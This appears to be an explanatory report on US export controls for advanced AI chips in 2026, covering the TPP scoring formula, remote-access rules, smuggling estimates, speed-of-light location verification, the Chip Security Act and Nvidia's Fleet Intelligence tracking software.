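Export controls restrict access to compute before anyone has used it. The United States scores each advanced chip and uses the score to help decide whether a company needs a licence to export it. Since November 2026, it has also used the score to limit how much computing power a foreign data centre may rent to Chinese companies. To enforce these rules, the government has to know where the chips are after they are sold, and tracking them is often harder than scoring them.

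### How a chip gets its score

In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring licences to sell advanced AI chips to China. The rule covered only chips that met two conditions. A chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, had to be at least 4,800. The chip also had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, a condition included because large clusters need fast connections.

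Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 for Chinese customers. It was just as fast at AI arithmetic but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900, so it met only one condition and fell outside the rule. According to CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, BIS concluded that Nvidia's slightly weaker chips still offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". DeepSeek's figures point the same way. The company reported pre-training DeepSeek-V3 in about 2.66 million H800-hours. For 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, that is 35 per cent of the chips' 16-bit peak, compared with Meta's 41 per cent for Llama on H100s. (The comparison flatters the H800, because DeepSeek did much of the work with faster 8-bit numbers.)

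The 2023 revision, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), dropped the interconnect condition. It kept the speed score under the name total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × M × b,

where M is the number of multiply-and-add steps the chip can do per second, in trillions, and b is the bit length. The 2 settles the old question of whether such a step is one operation or two. Datasheet speeds normally count two already, so for the H100

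TPP = 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800,

or 3.3 times the limit of 4,800. The 8-bit speed gives the same answer, since 1,979 × 8 is also about 15,800, so the number format doesn't matter here as it did for the cluster threshold in President Biden's executive order. The definition also excludes sparse speeds.

The revision also introduced performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. The H100's silicon measures 814 square millimetres, so its density is 19.4. A chip needs a licence if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92. Without the second test, a manufacturer could sell quarter-sized H100s without a licence, each with a TPP of about 3,950, and a customer could buy four to match the TPP of one H100. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes a further "gray zone" of weaker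 chips that exporters had to report to the government before selling.

| Chip | Data exchange (GB/s) | TPP | Density | Covered in 2022? | Covered in 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| H100 | 900 | 15,800 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 400 | 15,800 | 19.4 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 900 | 2,368 | 2.9 | No | No |

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the revision. The chip has only 15 per cent of the H100's TPP, but its memory is faster. TPP doesn't measure memory, which matters a great deal for running trained models. The US government dealt with the H20 separately in April 2025, when it told Nvidia that it would need a licence to export that chip too.

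### The rules in December 2026

Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* lists the rules for China as of September 2026. The United States barred sales of the A100, the H100 and the Blackwell generation, and considered applications for the H20, the H200 and AMD's MI325X case by case. Total processing performance (TPP) doesn't account for the H200's more lenient treatment, because the H200 and the H100 have the same peak speed and therefore the same TPP. The H200 differs in having more and faster memory.

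According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), the licences for China limit total shipments to half of equivalent shipments to users in the United States. Sellers must also identify the final users and prevent unauthorised remote access. The institute thinks this will be very difficult to verify inside China, where civilian and military uses overlap. So far the licences have had little effect on sales. In August Nvidia put its revenue from Chinese data centres at near zero, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, and the Chinese government discourages companies from buying American chips.

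Until November 2026 the controls applied to shipments, so a Chinese company that couldn't buy Blackwell chips could rent them in Southeast Asia, as The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) explains. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes a new rule, in effect since 19 November, that requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Exporters are exempt if the final user's parent company is American, but they must then report the chips' total processing performance (TPP), quantity and destination every month. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that exports to the United Arab Emirates also need a licence, except in transactions among approved companies.

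The other main part applies worldwide. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that gives companies from China and certain other countries remote access to more than 12 million TPP. Computing used only to recommend products or content is exempt. Data centre operators that already sold more than the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. If an operator won't say enough about its customers, the rule presumes that the supplier knew.

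Twelve million TPP is about 760 H100s. Dividing it by 16 bits gives a speed of 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. At 40 per cent utilisation, a customer renting that much for 90 days could do

7.5 × 10¹⁷ × 7.8 × 10⁶ × 0.4 ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

less than a quarter of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Repeating DeepSeek-V3's pre-training would take about four months. The limit therefore prevents unlicensed frontier training at a single site but leaves plenty of room for smaller models. It applies to the combined capacity of data centres that share workloads, so dividing a run between linked sites doesn't avoid it.

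TPP is easy to check because anyone can calculate it from a chip's published speed. It is much harder to establish how much of the capacity a Chinese company can use. Holland & Knight note that the rule also covers customers from other countries who train models for a Chinese company. To find them, a data centre has to know who its customers are training models for, as well as their nationality.

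### How many restricted chips have reached China

The best-known estimate, from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, is that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000 (CNAS, 2025). Because smuggled chips are concealed, any such estimate has to extrapolate from the cases that reporters and investigators find. Kellerman, in *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, relays that 140,000 chips would account for about 10 per cent of China's training capacity and 6 per cent of its inference capacity, though the high-end shares are 40 and 30 per cent.

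Tom's Hardware cites a higher estimate from Epoch AI, that smuggled chips provide around a third of China's AI compute and possibly most of it. If China has a tenth of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents, or 2 million, a third would be about 670,000. Epoch AI based the one-tenth share partly on customs records. If the 2 million leaves out all the smuggled chips, they would have to add another 1 million H100-equivalents to make up a third of China's total.

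Documented cases are far smaller. C4ADS (2026), a report by a nonprofit funded mostly by the US government, traces individual transactions. The transactions that Tom's Hardware itemises total about $22 million over several years, or roughly 700 chips at $30,000 each. Criminal cases involve larger sums. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) reports that in October 2026 US authorities arrested a man accused of sending China servers worth more than $300 million.

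The total number of diverted chips may depend heavily on one customer. C4ADS links $4.6 billion in hardware purchases to Megaspeed, a Singapore company under criminal investigation in the United States. At $30,000 a chip, that would be about 150,000 chips, more than the median estimate for all smuggling in 2024. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that Nvidia had "counted every one" of its chips there, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. If he is right, none of those chips were diverted.

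Nvidia considers the problem insignificant. In an October statement, it compared the diversion that authorities and the media had found to a drop in the ocean of China's existing capacity (Infobae, 2026, relaying an article in MIT Technology Review). This is a fair description of the C4ADS transactions, but it doesn't contradict the larger estimates, because they are mostly about chips nobody has found. Nvidia also had a commercial interest in avoiding tighter controls.

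A new technique can identify the type of chip that trained a model but not the chip's location. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* describes work by UnemploymentLabs, an independent group. Before training, a computer fills a model with random numbers, whose pattern depends partly on how many processing units the chip has. Hopper chips have 132, while Blackwell chips have 148 or 152. The group found Blackwell patterns in DeepSeek V4 and several other Chinese models with public parameters. The developers could have rented those chips legally in another country, so the finding can't be used to count smuggled chips.

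### Locating a chip by its response time

Satellite positioning is a poor way to find a chip in a data centre. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* points out that the signals often don't get through the walls and that a dishonest owner can fake them. The main alternative relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light:

1. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a message.
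2. The chip signs its answer with a secret key stored in its hardware, which shows which chip it is.
3. The server measures how long the answer took and calculates the greatest distance the signal could have covered.
4. Other servers do the same, and the chip must be within range of all of them.

If t is the time for the round trip and c is the speed of light, the distance d is at most

d = ct / 2.

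Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond. A round trip of 1 ms leaves half a millisecond each way, so the chip is within 150 kilometres. Signals in optical fibre travel 200 kilometres in a millisecond, which would reduce the maximum distance to 100 kilometres. A regulator can use that speed only if it is sure the whole connection is fibre. *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location*, a post on LessWrong, gives both speeds but does not halve the round trip, so its distances are twice what they should be.

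Enforcing export controls doesn't require locating chips very precisely. Suppose a server in Singapore checks a chip that should be in southern Malaysia. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 1,950 kilometres from Singapore, and light needs 13 ms to get there and back. Any answer within 12 ms therefore proves that the chip isn't in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland, even if network delays took up most of that time. A server in Hanoi would be less than 150 kilometres from the Chinese border, so even an answer within 1 ms would leave some doubt about whether the chip was in China. A second server on the other side of the chip might remove that doubt.

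A fast answer shows that the chip is close, because extra delay can only make it look further away, but a slow answer may come from a distant chip or a congested network. The LessWrong post reports response times from British Columbia to Microsoft data centres in the western United States, some so slow that by its formula the servers could have been across the Pacific. A regulator who treated every slow answer as evidence of smuggling would accuse many honest owners.

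Researchers can also use response times to estimate a computer's most probable location. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper based on interviews with seven professors, reports median errors below 100 kilometres in published studies, depending on how many landmark servers are nearby. But half of the errors are larger than the median, so these estimates are weaker evidence than the limit set by the speed of light.

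Even a fast answer proves only that something with the chip's key is nearby. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip might extract the key. They propose recognising chips by tiny differences in their hardware instead, and re-identified up to 100 per cent of them in small tests. The location check also requires the chip to be switched on and connected, so it reveals little during shipping and storage, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* from IAPS, an AI policy think tank. And it doesn't show who is using the chip. A chip in Singapore, for example, could be serving an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China (Hoefer 2025, *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*).

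### Response times, inspections and sworn statements

| Method | What it establishes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sworn statement | That someone has accepted legal responsibility for the claim | Contains no measurement |
| Inspection | That particular chips were at the site on that day | Needs staff and access to the site |
| Response time | That a chip's key is within a certain distance of a server | Works only for chips that are running and connected |

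In September 2026 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, published a study by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen that compared ways of verifying where chips are. They found that inspections and response-time checks were the two best methods and that response-time checks were more cost-effective, according to the summaries in CSET's *Export Controls*. They recommend relying mostly on response-time checks, supplemented by a small number of inspections.

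Combining remote checks with physical inspections makes sense because each method covers the other's main weakness. A server can often check every connected chip in a fleet, but it can't determine whether a chip that doesn't respond is broken, in storage or in another country. An inspector can find out in person, and needs to check only a random sample, as in Shavit's proposal. If an owner has moved 5 per cent of its chips elsewhere, asking to see 59 chips chosen at random by serial number gives a 95 per cent chance of including at least one that is missing, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. If a server has already listed the chips that don't respond, inspectors can start with those.

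Sworn statements cost almost nothing, and prosecutors can later use them as evidence. But a company that is already deceiving the government about its chips has little reason to be honest in a sworn statement.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would make verification compulsory. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster sponsor it in the House. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, advanced chips would need location verification within 180 days of the bill becoming law, and the government would then study stronger measures. Exporters would have to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The bill's text as introduced in the House (U.S. House of Representatives, *Chip Security Act*, 2025) also suggests that better tracking could allow larger and faster shipments to more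 countries.

According to Infobae, the bill allows inspections and sworn statements as alternatives to response-time checks. A chipmaker could therefore comply by using the weakest method in the table, unless the Commerce Department demanded more.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026. The Senate has since added it to its version of the annual defence bill, along with two others. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more say over chip exports, and the Match Act would press allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* reports that the White House had suggested changes without endorsing the three bills. They were still pending on 3 December, when Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* quoted the head of an advocacy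 group who gave at least a couple of the chip measures up to a 65 per cent chance of passing.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March as untested and possibly unworkable. Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do what the bill requires, though they never put this in writing and Nvidia hasn't confirmed it. His account fits with TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*, which reported that Nvidia had privately demonstrated software that estimates a chip's location from response times. The main doubt about feasibility is now how well the method works on millions of chips whose owners may not want to cooperate.

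The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act a bipartisan solution to chip smuggling* accepts that software checks are easier to deceive than protections built into the hardware, but argues that they would still deter large projects because a smuggler would have to falsify the location of thousands of chips. Shao (2026), writing in a law journal, argues that the bill is ambiguously worded and lacks ways to enforce its requirements, so it could harm American chipmakers without stopping diversion.

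Others fear that tracking will lead to remote control. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* warns that officials might later require switches that disable chips. The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act* replies that the bill's text says it doesn't require one. That answers the objection to this bill, but the objection may still apply to later ones. Foster told MIT Technology Review that he would propose a stricter law in 2027, requiring each advanced chip to verify a licence before it could connect.

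### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

On 30 November 2026, the day before Huang was due to answer questions in Congress, Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas specialist AI cloud providers to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Nvidia introduced the software in 2025 to help customers monitor their chips. Customers can now use it to show BIS auditors which chips they have and where, and Nvidia will also check sites after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking*.

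TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that a program the customer installs on its servers collects data about the chips and sends it to a service run by Nvidia. The tool works with the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, but it can cryptographically verify the identity of only Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. It therefore lacks the part of a location check that identifies the responding chip for the H100 and H200, which are Hopper chips.

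Nvidia hasn't given a start date or explained how the tool will determine location in an audit. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that the company has disclosed no penalties for refusing. Nvidia would also run the system that checks its own customers, so an auditor who wanted independent evidence would need other landmark servers or an inspection.

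Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, a small part of what Nvidia has sold. Huang counted 7 million chips outside China in late 2025. If they were distributed as Epoch AI estimates for all AI compute, about 1.4 million were in third countries, where diversion is the main concern. Fleet Intelligence would then cover about 7 per cent of those 1.4 million, even if none of the chips it monitors were in the United States.
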